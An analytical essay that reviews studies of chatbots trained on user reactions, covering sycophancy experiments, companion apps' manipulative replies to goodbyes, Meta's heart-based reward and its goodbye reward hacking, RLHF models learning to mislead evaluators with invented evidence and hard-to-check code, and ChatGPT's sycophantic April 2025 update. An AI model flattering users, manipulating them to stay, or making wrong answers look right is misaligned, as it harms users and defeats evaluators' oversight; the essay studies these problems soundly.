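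Many people also tend to agree with whatever is put to them, a habit known as *acquiescence*. Its effect depends on the wording. Guo's participants said how far they agreed with "I feel regret about this phone use session", so acquiescence would have exaggerated regret. When Facebook asks whether a post is worth your time, acquiescence exaggerates approval. If the exaggeration is equal for every session, comparisons between sessions are still valid and only the overall level is wrong. A more serious possibility is that participants know which answers are respectable and answer accordingly. Most people have heard that scrolling wastes time and messaging a friend doesn't, and that belief alone could produce some of the pattern Guo found.

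Platforms also find that survey answers depend on how they ask the question. Staff at the workshop said that users often answer quite differently when asked whether a post angers them than when asked whether it would anger people in general. Users rarely give anything but a 4 or a 5 on five-point scales, so YouTube has used a scale running from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". Cunningham and colleagues also point out that a company can try out wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a change it already wants to make.

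### What agreement and disagreement can establish

The earlier formula for a logged score, M = A + C, adds the effect of the cue, C, to considered approval, A. A survey score can be written in the same way as S = A + B, where B is everything that distorts the answer, such as haste, acquiescence or a wish to look good. With both scores on the same scale,

M − S = C − B

What people did and what they said both reflect approval, so a gap between them shows that at least one of the measures is distorted, but not which one. The lower ratings for the political posts Twitter selected could mean that anger draws clicks people don't endorse, or that people are reluctant to admit what they enjoy. Changing the cue while keeping the survey the same would help to distinguish these explanations. If a plainer headline lowers the clicks but not the ratings, the distortion was probably in the clicks.

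Agreement between behaviour and survey answers is informative about approval only if the distortions in the two measures have different causes. Suppose behaviour is approval plus a cue effect, and survey answers are approval plus a survey distortion. If approval, the cue effect and the survey distortion are independent, with variances of 1, 3 and 2, the correlation between behaviour and answers is 1/√(4 × 3), or about 0.29, and all of it comes from approval. If the two distortions share a cause and have a covariance of 1, the correlation doubles to 0.58, although neither measure tracks approval any better.

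A test at Kuaishou gives fairly convincing evidence that what people do and what they say they want can agree. *Learning and Optimization of Implicit Negative Feedback for Industrial Short-video Recommender System* (Pan, Chang and colleagues, 2023) describes a recommender that was changed to also learn from quick skips, where someone leaves a video within three seconds. In a seven-day A/B test of the change, viewing rose, good questionnaire ratings rose by about 1 percent, and people used the "reduce similar videos" button slightly less. Inertia can inflate viewing and haste can distort questionnaire answers, but it isn't obvious why either would improve all three measures at once. Agreement is harder to interpret when a chatbot compliments its user, because the same warm feeling could lengthen the conversation and raise the rating at the end.

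## Experiments on how a chatbot's wording changes ratings and replies

A chatbot's cue is usually part of its answer, so researchers can't simply remove it the way they can withhold a news alert without changing the story. The compliment that makes someone press the heart button may be in the same sentence as the advice they asked for. Experimenters therefore write two versions of a reply, give them to different people and compare the responses. In these experiments, wording raised ratings moderately, and one kind of goodbye multiplied the number of messages people sent. Few of the reactions were reflexes, though, and some may have been sincere preferences.

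### Taking the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute from a Reddit forum where readers vote on who is in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what that person had done. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own past for eight turns with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or critical. The table gives the effect of the sycophantic version, in points on scales from 1 to 7.

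| Outcome | Imagined dispute, tone also varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, stated author also varied (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of coming back for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

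A developer who collects ratings and return visits would see only the last two rows, which both favour the replies that made people less willing to apologise. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the imagined disputes. Three quarters apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with half after a sycophantic one.

The gain in ratings is modest: its margin of error in the live chats implies a Cohen's d of about 0.33. If ratings follow a normal distribution, a rating from the sycophantic group would be higher than one from the critical group about 59 percent of the time. But training can turn a small average advantage into consistent behavior, because a reward model that has learned the gap correctly will score the sycophantic reply higher every time, other things being equal.

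The same researchers found that sycophancy was already common in 11 models then in wide use, including GPT-4o. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the forum had judged the poster to be wrong, the models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time. Training on ratings could be expected to produce this result, but the comparison doesn't show that it did.

The experiments have two weaknesses. First, they had no neutral reply, because participants tended to read attempts at neutrality as approval. Some of the gap may so come from people giving lower ratings to a chatbot that told them off, and a reward model would learn from that too. Second, nobody knew who had been in the wrong in the live chats. In the preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say they deliberately asked for ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts, so some participants may have deserved the support they got.

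A reply's friendliness mattered less than which side it took in the dispute. In one experiment, the rated quality of warm, human-sounding replies did not differ significantly from that of neutral, machine-like ones. Identical replies scored 0.64 points higher when the researchers said a person had written them. Participants who thought they were reading AI advice trusted it less, but the advice changed their view of the dispute just as much.

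Participants seem to have approved of the sycophantic advice because they thought it was good, rather than by reflex. Those in the live chats had eight turns to form an opinion, and many people described the sycophantic replies as objective or fair. But Cheng and colleagues didn't test whether people would change their ratings on reflection. Each participant saw only one kind of reply, and nobody asked them again after they had made up with the other person or failed to.

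### Liking praise after noticing it

Showing people both versions of a reply gets closer to their considered approval. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), 34 regular chatbot users, all under 30, compared 11 pairs of replies. One reply in each pair contained a *dark pattern*, a manipulative or deceptive tactic that steers people towards something they might not otherwise do or believe. Interviewers asked whether either reply felt manipulative. If a participant saw nothing wrong, the interviewer explained the tactic and then asked which reply they preferred.

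In the flattery pair, a user asks a chatbot to guess their IQ and gets an extravagantly high estimate. Only 17 of the 34 participants noticed anything manipulative, while 31 noticed when a chatbot slipped product recommendations into advice about sleep. Participants expected chatbots to be nice, so many took the flattery for ordinary politeness.

Of the 25 participants counted as recognising the flattery, 8 still preferred the flattering reply. The 25 presumably include people who needed the explanation to recognise it. One of the 8 didn't entirely believe the estimate but found it satisfying. A heart from this person would be sound feedback about what they like, even if a developer has other reasons not to train a chatbot to flatter. Flattery wasn't the only attraction, because the same participant also wanted an exact number, which only the flattering reply gave.

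Another pair had the opposite result for at least one participant. In it, a user announces that they have stopped taking their medication, and the chatbot congratulates them on their spiritual courage. The participant found this reply heart-warming, but felt deceived by it after reading the alternative, which advised talking to a doctor. The participant had learned nothing new about the user, only what else the chatbot could have written. If they had pressed a heart after the first reply, they would have wanted to take it back a minute later.

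Participants preferred the manipulative reply in 57 of the 310 cases where they recognised the tactic. The true share may be higher, since it's awkward to tell an interviewer that you prefer flattery. The study is too small to estimate how common it is to enjoy praise while recognising the tactic, but it shows that raters can approve of a compliment for different reasons.

### Wrong answers that look right

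Ratings can also be wrong when the rater is trying hard to be accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes a model's answers more correct or only more convincing. They used two small models that are long out of date, one for questions about long passages and one for programming problems. People judged answers to 250 problems of each kind without knowing whether each answer came from before or after training.

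The 35 people who judged the reading answers had three minutes for each. They saw the passage, the question, two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. Ten students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. The researchers paid more for correct judgements. They trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model.

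| Task | What the reward was based on | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Judgements by people with no time limit | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading | Votes from the public site Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | The two simplest tests for each problem | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. After training, the reading model gave more consistent arguments for its wrong answers and made up more plausible evidence, such as statistics. The programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to check by eye but passed the few simple tests that people tend to write. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 27 percent of the full set, compared with 58 percent for the untrained model's program.

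After training, the model's errors were harder to find, so the evaluators made more mistakes even though they worked no faster. The reading evaluators used their full three minutes both before and after training. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote a few more tests. The evaluators' mistaken approval contaminated the feedback, but it wasn't a reflex. They would presumably withdraw it if someone showed them the error, but pausing longer before giving it wouldn't have helped.

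Careful feedback didn't prevent the problem either. The reward model in the table's first row learned from people who had been told to do their best and take as long as they liked, and wrong answers still became much more persuasive. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often. Rewarding correctness requires someone to know the right answer. In this study, several readers without a time limit had settled the answer to each reading question, and the programs came with a full set of tests, but there is no such answer key for advice about a quarrel with a friend.

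### Bold type, length and vocabulary

On sites like Chatbot Arena, a visitor asks two anonymous models a question and votes for the better answer. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government. They tested whether an answer's look and style are associated with winning, after accounting for the general strength of the model that wrote it.

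Their method extends the *Bradley–Terry model*, which turns wins and losses into a strength for each competitor, as chess ratings do. With presentation added, it becomes

log(odds that A wins) = β_A − β_B + Σ γ_f Δ_f

Here β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models. Δ_f is the difference between the two answers in a feature *f*, such as the amount of bold type, measured in standard deviations. γ_f is how strongly that feature goes with winning once the other features are taken into account. If two models are equally strong and one answer has one standard deviation more bold type than the other, its odds of winning rise by 11 percent, from even to 1.11 to 1, or a 52.6 percent chance.

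| One standard deviation more of | Rise in odds | Chance of winning between equal models |
|---|---|---|
| Varied vocabulary | 16.8% | 53.9% |
| Bold type | 11.0% | 52.6% |
| Length | 8.3% | 52.0% |
| Headings | 6.8% | 51.6% |
| Emoji | 3.3% | 50.8% |

Each effect is small, but they compound. An answer one standard deviation ahead on vocabulary, bold type and length would win 58 percent of the time against an equally strong rival. Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking, including gpt-oss-120b, which fell 48 places.

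These are associations, because nobody added bold type to answers at random. Models that use more bold type may also explain things better in ways the analysis didn't measure. Length is especially hard to interpret, because a longer answer may be more complete. Zilinskas and colleagues found no evidence that removing the influence of presentation brought the ranking closer to independent tests of ability, as it should if presentation only misled voters. They recommend publishing both the adjusted and unadjusted rankings.

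Varied vocabulary had a stronger association with votes than bold type did. Readers can see bold type at a glance but notice varied vocabulary only by reading, so many voters probably read the answers instead of voting by reflex. In conversations that had gone on for several turns before the vote, bold type mattered much less, while vocabulary mattered about as much as before. Perhaps first impressions wear off as people spend longer with a model. But the visitors decided whether to continue, and those who did may have been more careful readers from the start.

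Readers disagree about long answers. In one of the pairs that Shi and colleagues showed to 34 participants, a chatbot gave a needlessly long explanation of a simple coding bug. Nineteen saw the padding as manipulative, and one complained that it wasted their time. Others saw it as thorough. A vote for the longer answer could therefore come from someone who values the detail or from someone who assumes that more text means more work. A randomised test could distinguish these two reasons by lengthening some answers with repetition and others with useful detail.

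### Answering a goodbye

Many chatbot companies track whether people keep writing as well as how they rate replies. Continued writing can be a much weaker sign of approval than a rating, because people who give a rating are at least expressing an opinion. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied apps that offer a chatbot as a friend or partner. People often say goodbye to these chatbots before they close the app. In three sets of real conversations, 11 to 23 percent contained a goodbye, and the share rose above half in some of the longest ones.

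The researchers had GPT-4o play the user in 200 conversations with each of six companion apps. In each conversation, it exchanged four messages with the companion and then said it was leaving. Across five of the apps, 37.4 percent of the replies to this goodbye used guilt, pleading, curiosity or similar means to try to keep the user from leaving. The share ranged from 13.5 percent for Chai to 59 percent for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for mental wellness, produced no such replies.

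The researchers then tested the effect on 1,161 people. Each chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye when told to, and received one of six replies chosen at random. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a goodbye and one of the replies in a fictional app, then rated on a 100-point scale how likely they would be to stop using the app.

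| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Curiosity hook: wants to say one more thing | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint: grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure: complains of getting no answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Plea: needs the user and exists only for them | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

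All five manipulative replies kept people chatting longer than the neutral one. Training a system to maximise the number of messages would favour the curiosity hook, followed by the reply in which the chatbot describes grabbing the user's arm, which made people most want to quit.

The extra messages were often attempts to leave, though a log that counts messages would record them as engagement. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people wrote back, and in 75 percent of them the person repeated that they were going. About 43 percent were polite about it and 15 percent objected, for instance by asking whether the chatbot was threatening them.

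Participants also reported how they had felt when they read the reply, and the researchers estimated how much of the increase each feeling explained. Anger explained some of the extra messages and words for every tactic, but not the extra time, which is consistent with people sending short, irritated answers. Curiosity explained part of the effect of the hook. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of it. Because participants reported their feelings after the chat, some may have inferred them from what they had done.

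A second experiment, with 1,160 people, avoids most of that difficulty by comparing the average feelings of randomly assigned groups. The hook raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 points out of 100, while expected enjoyment stayed at about 57. The hook's effect didn't depend on whether people had chatted for 5 minutes or 15.

This is the clearest case of a chatbot raising engagement without raising approval, but the size of the effect is hard to interpret. Participants said goodbye because they were instructed to, and some may not have minded staying. The neutral reply also closed the conversation, whereas the others called for an answer. Someone who wants to hear the "one more thing" has to write back at least once. An innocent question, such as whether the user would like a reminder tomorrow, might also have produced more messages than a plain farewell. Comparing the hook with such a question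 would separate the effect of manipulation from that of ordinary turn-taking.

The replies weren't reflexes either. People who answered politely were following a rule of conversation that serves them well with other people. Those who responded to the curiosity hook wanted to know something, and may have been glad they asked. The researchers measured whether people thought it would be fun to continue, but not whether they were glad afterwards that they had. For the pleas and the restraint, the irritated answers and the wish to quit make it unlikely that people approved on reflection. For the curiosity hook, the evidence shows only that enjoyment wasn't the reason people stayed.

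How often chatbots use a manipulative tactic is a poor guide to how well it works. In the apps, the most common tactic was expressing surprise that the user was leaving, at 34 percent of manipulative answers. Hooks that promised some benefit for staying made up only 16 percent, although the hook was by far the most effective tactic in the experiment. If the companies had been training on replies to goodbyes, hooks should have been more common. This is weak evidence that the messages came from something else, such as the dramatic style of role-play.

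A much larger Google DeepMind study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), also found that how often a model used manipulative tactics didn't consistently predict whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour. The study included 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some of them discussed public policy, money or health with a model instructed to argue for one side. In one version, the model was also instructed to use manipulative tactics.

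Curiosity seems less likely to keep people in a conversation when they sense an intention to manipulate them, according to the HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), which summarises the research on goodbyes. But readers of the fictional exchange were no more inclined to quit the app or warn others about it after a curiosity hook than after a neutral goodbye, even though they rated the hook as more manipulative.

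That makes the hook hard to detect from usage data alone. Facebook discovered that its excess notifications were harmful because people gradually came back less often. A long enough experiment might reveal the same effect in a companion app that pleaded with its users. But if the quitting intentions in De Freitas and colleagues' study are a good guide, curiosity hooks would lengthen conversations without driving more users away, even if many of them would rather have stopped sooner.

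## Chatbots trained on their users' reactions: what developers reported

In the experiments on goodbyes, the researchers chose the manipulative replies themselves, so the results don't show whether training on users' reactions would lead a chatbot to such replies. The best evidence on that comes from companies that tried such training on live products. Meta trained chatbots on heart and thumb reactions, OpenAI added thumb ratings to the training of ChatGPT, and Cursor, which makes a code editor, trained on whether programmers accepted its suggestions. All three ended up with some behaviour they didn't want, but provoked reactions were only part of the cause. In some cases people probably meant their approval but the software credited it to the wrong message, and in others the model learned to avoid feedback altogether.

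### Hearts at Meta

Meta AI chatbot users can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, and they do so for about one reply in a thousand. Han and colleagues chose hearts as a training signal because a heart is clearly positive, even this low rate yields plenty of data at Meta's scale, and people who give hearts are more likely to keep using the chatbot.

The researchers trained the reward model on a million replies, each with up to ten preceding turns of conversation, labelled 1 if the user had given a heart and 0 if not. Because hearts are so rare, they over-sampled replies with hearts until these made up a tenth of the examples. Given a conversation and a reply, the model estimates the chance that the user will give a heart.

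Meta then trained three versions of a chatbot based on Llama 3, its model family from 2024. Each version had a reward for helpfulness, weighted 0.7, and one for safety, weighted 0.3, both learned from expert annotators. The versions differed only in the weight on hearts. In training, the chatbot wrote four replies to each prompt, and an update moved it towards the one that scored best, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Meta then assigned users at random to the three versions and counted the hearts over at least a million prompts for each.

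| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million prompts | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Increase in hearts | | 9.7% | 28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies to adversarial prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28 percent increase is reliable, but the 9.7 percent increase is less certain than it looks. Its margin of error runs from under 1 percent to almost 19 percent, and that range assumes the prompts are independent. One enthusiastic user can leave dozens of hearts, so the true range is probably wider.

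Han and colleagues reported that helpfulness fell by 4 percent for the moderate version and 16 percent for the aggressive one. Both figures measure a reward model's score, not what users said. The score has no natural zero, so a percentage of it means little. The gap in points is more informative, because the Bradley–Terry model on which the helpfulness scores are based can convert it into the probability that annotators would prefer one reply to another. If the gap were the same on every prompt, the aggressive version's gap of 0.25 points would mean that annotators preferred the baseline's reply about 56 percent of the time. For the moderate version, the figure would be about 52 percent.

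Han and colleagues found that the rewards for hearts and helpfulness mostly rose and fell together, so the fall in helpfulness doesn't show that people give hearts to unhelpful replies either. They attribute the fall to a limited amount of training, since training the model to earn hearts leaves less for making it helpful. Adding any third objective might have had a similar effect. To tell the two explanations apart, Meta would have to train another version with a weight of 0.3 on a harmless objective and see how far its helpfulness fell.

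### Do farewells draw hearts?

The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye for no reason. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, it wished them well and said "Bye!" every time. Even the moderate version answered one user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting and wishing them a wonderful day. Han and colleagues call the repeated goodbyes reward hacking. They found a likely cause in their data, where replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get a heart.

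But the word "bye" explains very little of the increase in hearts. Per million replies, the aggressive version sent about 20,800 more containing the word than the baseline did. If the word itself doubles the chance of a heart, from 0.1 to 0.2 percent, those extra replies would bring in about 21 of the 280 additional hearts, or 2 of the 28 percentage points. If the researchers measured the doubling in their training set, where hearts were over-sampled, the real ratio would be nearer 2.25, and the word would account for 2.6 points.

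Most of the increase must have another cause, and Han and colleagues think it's the tone. The replies became more cheerful but didn't get longer. They had more exclamation marks, and software that rates sentiment scored them as more positive. Among the most common uses of the chatbot, hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where one would expect warmth to matter most.

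The calculation covers only replies with the word "bye", but a chatbot can end a conversation in many other ways. The reward model gave a high score to one reply that wished the user "a blessed day filled with joy, love, and positivity" without saying "bye". Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Counting one word therefore greatly understates how much training changed the way the chatbot ended its messages, and warm closings in general may have contributed well over 2 points.

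It's also unclear whether farewells cause people to press the heart, since hearts often come at the end of a conversation anyway. Someone who found a conversation useful may press the heart on the last message, which is often a goodbye because the user has just said goodbye. The approval is then real, and perhaps carefully considered, but it is for the whole conversation. The software credits it to the farewell, even though saying goodbye mid-conversation wouldn't bring the chatbot more hearts. Alternatively, an affectionate goodbye may prompt the user to press the heart in return, the way people return a wave. That would contaminate the feedback if the user wouldn't otherwise have approved.

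The live test can't separate these explanations because tone, questions and farewells all changed together. A better experiment would randomly give users either a plain or a warm farewell after they said goodbye. If users give hearts merely to mark the end of a conversation, both farewells would get the same number.

The 28 percent increase may also partly reflect shorter conversations, because Meta counted hearts per prompt, and a chatbot that ends conversations early gets fewer prompts. For example, if there are 100 conversations of ten prompts each and one ends with a heart, the rate is 0.1 percent. If the chatbot then ends each conversation after eight prompts and people behave exactly as before, there is still one heart, but the rate rises by a quarter, to 0.125 percent. Han and colleagues give no figures for conversation length, so it isn't possible to say how much of the increase came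 about this way, though counting hearts per user would settle it.

Training on heart reactions thus made the chatbot more likely to let people go, whereas the manipulative farewells in companion apps discourage people from leaving. A developer who rewarded continued conversation would have had reason to penalise this chatbot's goodbyes.

### Meta's case for using hearts

Paid annotators follow researchers' guidelines. Han and colleagues argue that the annotators' judgements may not match what ordinary users care about, and that the aim should be to satisfy users. They claim only that a heart is a practical stand-in for satisfaction, not a direct measure of it.

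Their main evidence is retention, measured by whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. They compared users who had given hearts or thumbs with those who hadn't, allowing for how many prompts they sent and images they made on the first day. Hearts had the strongest positive link with coming back, thumbs-up had a weaker one, and thumbs-down had a negative one.

Returning after a week is better evidence of approval than a single tap. But someone who likes chatbots will both give more hearts and come back more often, so the link between the two across people doesn't show that changing the replies to draw more hearts will bring anyone back. Meta could have checked this in the live test, because it had assigned people to the three versions at random, but it published results for hearts and not for return visits.

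The reward model predicts hearts well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained for hearts, its average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in how often users gave hearts when Meta tested those versions. Han and colleagues conclude that Meta can use the scores to block a new version that users would like less. The correlation supports this as far as hearts go, but it can't show that hearts track anything else, because a reward model that had perfectly learned which farewells draw hearts would also predict well.

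Han and colleagues acknowledge that their reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones, although some of the hearts it learned from had gone to factual answers that users thought were correct. It also gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely give a heart to a refusal. The researchers tried filtering out the examples that caused this, but it barely helped, so they left them in and relied on the safety reward to compensate. They warn that the heart model, used alone, would mostly reward a positive tone.

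### Why another Meta team stopped optimising reactions directly

Meta has also published the history of a different product, the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the underlying model. The stated goal was engagement, which the team measured in seven-day A/B tests by how regularly people chatted and how much they chatted when they visited. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch beat the one they replaced.

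The main reward came from trained annotators, who chose the more engaging of two replies. The team also trained models to predict whether users would give a reply a heart, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, write feedback, or carry on chatting within ten minutes. The predictions for thumbs-up and for carrying on agreed well with the annotators. Nie and colleagues still judged the reaction models unfit to use directly as rewards in reinforcement learning, and gave four reasons.

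The first is delayed feedback. A user who asks for help with a vague problem may answer a clarifying question, get a solution, and give only the solution a thumbs-up, even though the question made it possible. A model trained on the log therefore scores long answers above clarifying questions.

A related problem is that users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, amid thank-yous and good-nights, so the reaction model rewards these pleasantries wherever they appear. Han's team had found the same problem with hearts. Nie and colleagues say that this reproduces the sycophancy OpenAI found in ChatGPT, but the resemblance is loose, because wishing someone a good night is harmless compared with encouraging them in a bad decision.

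The mix of conversations is a third source of error. Some kinds of chat, such as romantic role-play and image-making, have very different ratios of positive to negative reactions. A model can then predict reactions well by recognising the kind of chat, without learning anything about quality. Suppose these two kinds are equally common, and users give a thumbs-up to 2 percent of replies in romantic role-play and 0.5 percent in image-making. Given one reply that got a thumbs-up and one that didn't, a model that picks the romantic reply, or picks at random if both are the same kind, will be right 65 percent of the time.

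This casts some doubt on a figure for Meta's heart model, which made the same sort of choice correctly 85 percent of the time. The two replies usually came from unrelated conversations, and hearts are more common in emotional ones, so some of that accuracy may come from recognizing emotional conversations. Han's team tested whether a reward model trained on unrelated conversations could still rank two answers to the same question. They took a public dataset of paired answers, kept one answer from each pair at random, and labelled it as preferred or not. Accuracy fell by only 3 percent. But choosing at random made good and bad labels equally likely for every kind of question, so the reward model couldn't have learned to predict the label from the kind of question, as the heart model may have done with emotional conversations.

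Lastly, the reaction models gave too much weight to the mood of earlier turns. A user who is already delighted is likely to give almost any reply a thumbs-up, which then counts in favor of the current reply.

All four problems could occur without reflexive reactions. Even if users thought carefully about every thumb rating, clarifying questions would still go unrewarded. Only the problem with endings might involve a cue, if the pleasantries prompt users to give a rating. The developers would need to know what each reaction was about, since asking users to think harder before reacting would not have fixed the reaction models.

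### The failure of version 12

The team's worst result came from a different part of the system, the models of annotators' preferences. Before each release, the team used these models to compare the new version's replies with the old one's. Successful versions usually won 50 to 65 percent of these comparisons. Version 12 won 70.7 percent on prompts from users but 43.7 percent on prompts from Meta's internal testers. After release, people who chatted used it 2.9 percent less than the previous version, and they came about as often as before.

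Nie and colleagues explain this as overfitting. Training had pushed the chatbot towards replies unlike those the preference model had learned from, so the model's scores for them were unreliable. They now treat a win rate above 65 percent or a wide gap between the two sets of prompts as a warning. The next three versions improved engagement again.

Version 12's faulty scores were predictions of what trained annotators would choose, so it is not an example of a chatbot misled by its users' reactions. Users' behaviour exposed the error, because engagement fell while predicted approval rose sharply. A reward model built on careful judgements can also be gamed, as Wen and colleagues found with answers that only looked right.

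Version 12 also used far more emoji than earlier versions, but a change of style during training isn't enough to show that people rewarded it. In a separate test, the team removed every emoji from the text before the reward model scored it, and the average number of emoji in a reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of training. The chatbot was copying the style of the earlier messages in each conversation, and training amplified this tendency. The heart experiment gives stronger evidence on this point because its baseline went through the same training without the hearts.

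After these experiences, Nie and colleagues still predicted whether users would give a thumbs-up or continue chatting, but used the predictions only to help rank candidate replies. For each prompt, a model writes several replies, software ranks them, and the best one becomes a training example if it scores above a threshold. A reply with a needless goodbye can win only if it is already among the candidates, and the annotators' preferences still count for more in the ranking than the predicted reactions.

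That limits the damage from each round but doesn't remove the bias. The team rebuilds the examples for every new version, so a small preference for pleasantries could accumulate. Han's team also trained by picking the best of a few replies, and repeated this over roughly 10,000 steps. The number of rounds and the weight on reactions probably matter more than the choice of method.

Combining predictions of continued chatting with predictions of thumbs-up ratings may help a little. People rarely carry on after a goodbye, so a model that predicts continued chatting should score farewells low, while one that predicts thumbs-up ratings should score them high. Both could still give high scores to a pleasant reply that makes the conversation hard to leave.

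### ChatGPT's sycophantic update

OpenAI's case is the best known but has the fewest published numbers. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's account a week later, the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

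OpenAI's update to ChatGPT added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its replies. The update also changed how the model used memory and added more recent data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. To illustrate how that can happen with invented numbers, suppose the primary reward puts a frank reply 1 point ahead of a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the balance by 0.4 points towards flattery. With any one change, the frank reply is still 0.6 points ahead. With all three, the flattering reply leads by 0.2, and training starts to push the model towards flattery. Even a small lead can change behaviour a lot, because training keeps pushing in the same direction.

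OpenAI calls this an early assessment and says only that each change may have played a part. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* attributes the sycophancy to training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and mentions no other cause. That is plausible, but showing it would require testing the same update without the ratings, and OpenAI's account includes no such test. The account supports the weaker conclusion that the ratings probably contributed.

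The failure to catch the problem is better documented. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried OpenAI's update seemed to like it. The update also did well in automated tests, though none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some of the expert testers, who chat with each new model before release, said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were mostly worried about tone and style and didn't mention sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' unease and released the update.

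The A/B test was unlikely to reveal a problem with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because it partly relied on them to judge the update. It also measured which of two replies people chose and how much they used ChatGPT, and flattery might well raise both. The testers knew how OpenAI wanted the model to behave and could check whether it did, so their vague complaint was better evidence than it seemed.

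User feedback was still of some use, since it was among the signals that OpenAI watched over the weekend when it discovered the problem. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. This may explain why feedback looked good before the release and bad afterwards. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single reply, and a user who is pleased to hear that one idea is brilliant may become suspicious only after hearing the same about the next four.

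Neither statement shows that the thumbs ratings were reflexive. Some people may have tapped the button in a moment of pleasure, while others may have thought about the reply and believed the praise, like the participants in Cheng's experiments who called sycophantic advice objective. Nobody has published a comparison of the ratings from that test with what the same people thought a month later.

### OpenAI's policy now

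OpenAI said it would revise how it collects and uses feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, add tests for sycophancy to its release process, and block a release over bad behaviour even if the A/B tests look good. It did not promise to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI publishes its rules for how its models should behave in a document called the *Model Spec*. The 2025 edition says that the company will not allow its models to be used for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. In March 2026, OpenAI explained that a section called "No other objectives" also commits it to optimising replies for the benefit of users and not for revenue.

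The current edition of the Model Spec came out on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents it as a reorganisation around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that the ban on manipulation is unchanged and quotes a new passage about approval. It says that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people when they most need its abilities. The model should also consider how someone might respond after learning more or thinking more carefully. For example, a user may later regret sending an angry email, and the model can raise this beforehand.

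This comes close to making considered approval the standard. But although the model may help people reflect, the passage forbids it to treat its guess about what they would eventually decide as a decision they have made. This guards against a chatbot ignoring a request because it has concluded that the user doesn't really want it.

These statements describe how the model should act and what OpenAI intends, but they leave out a lot about how the model is trained. A company can sincerely tell its model not to chase immediate approval and still train it with a reward that includes users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This is roughly what happened in April 2025, when the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy. Outsiders could judge the policy much better if they knew how much these ratings now count toward the reward and how OpenAI measures long-term satisfaction.

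### Learning from accepted code

Programmers who use Cursor see suggested edits as they type and can accept one by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes how the company uses accepted and rejected suggestions to train the model that makes them. The model handles over 400 million requests a day. Unwanted suggestions interrupt programmers' work, so the model has to learn when to show nothing.

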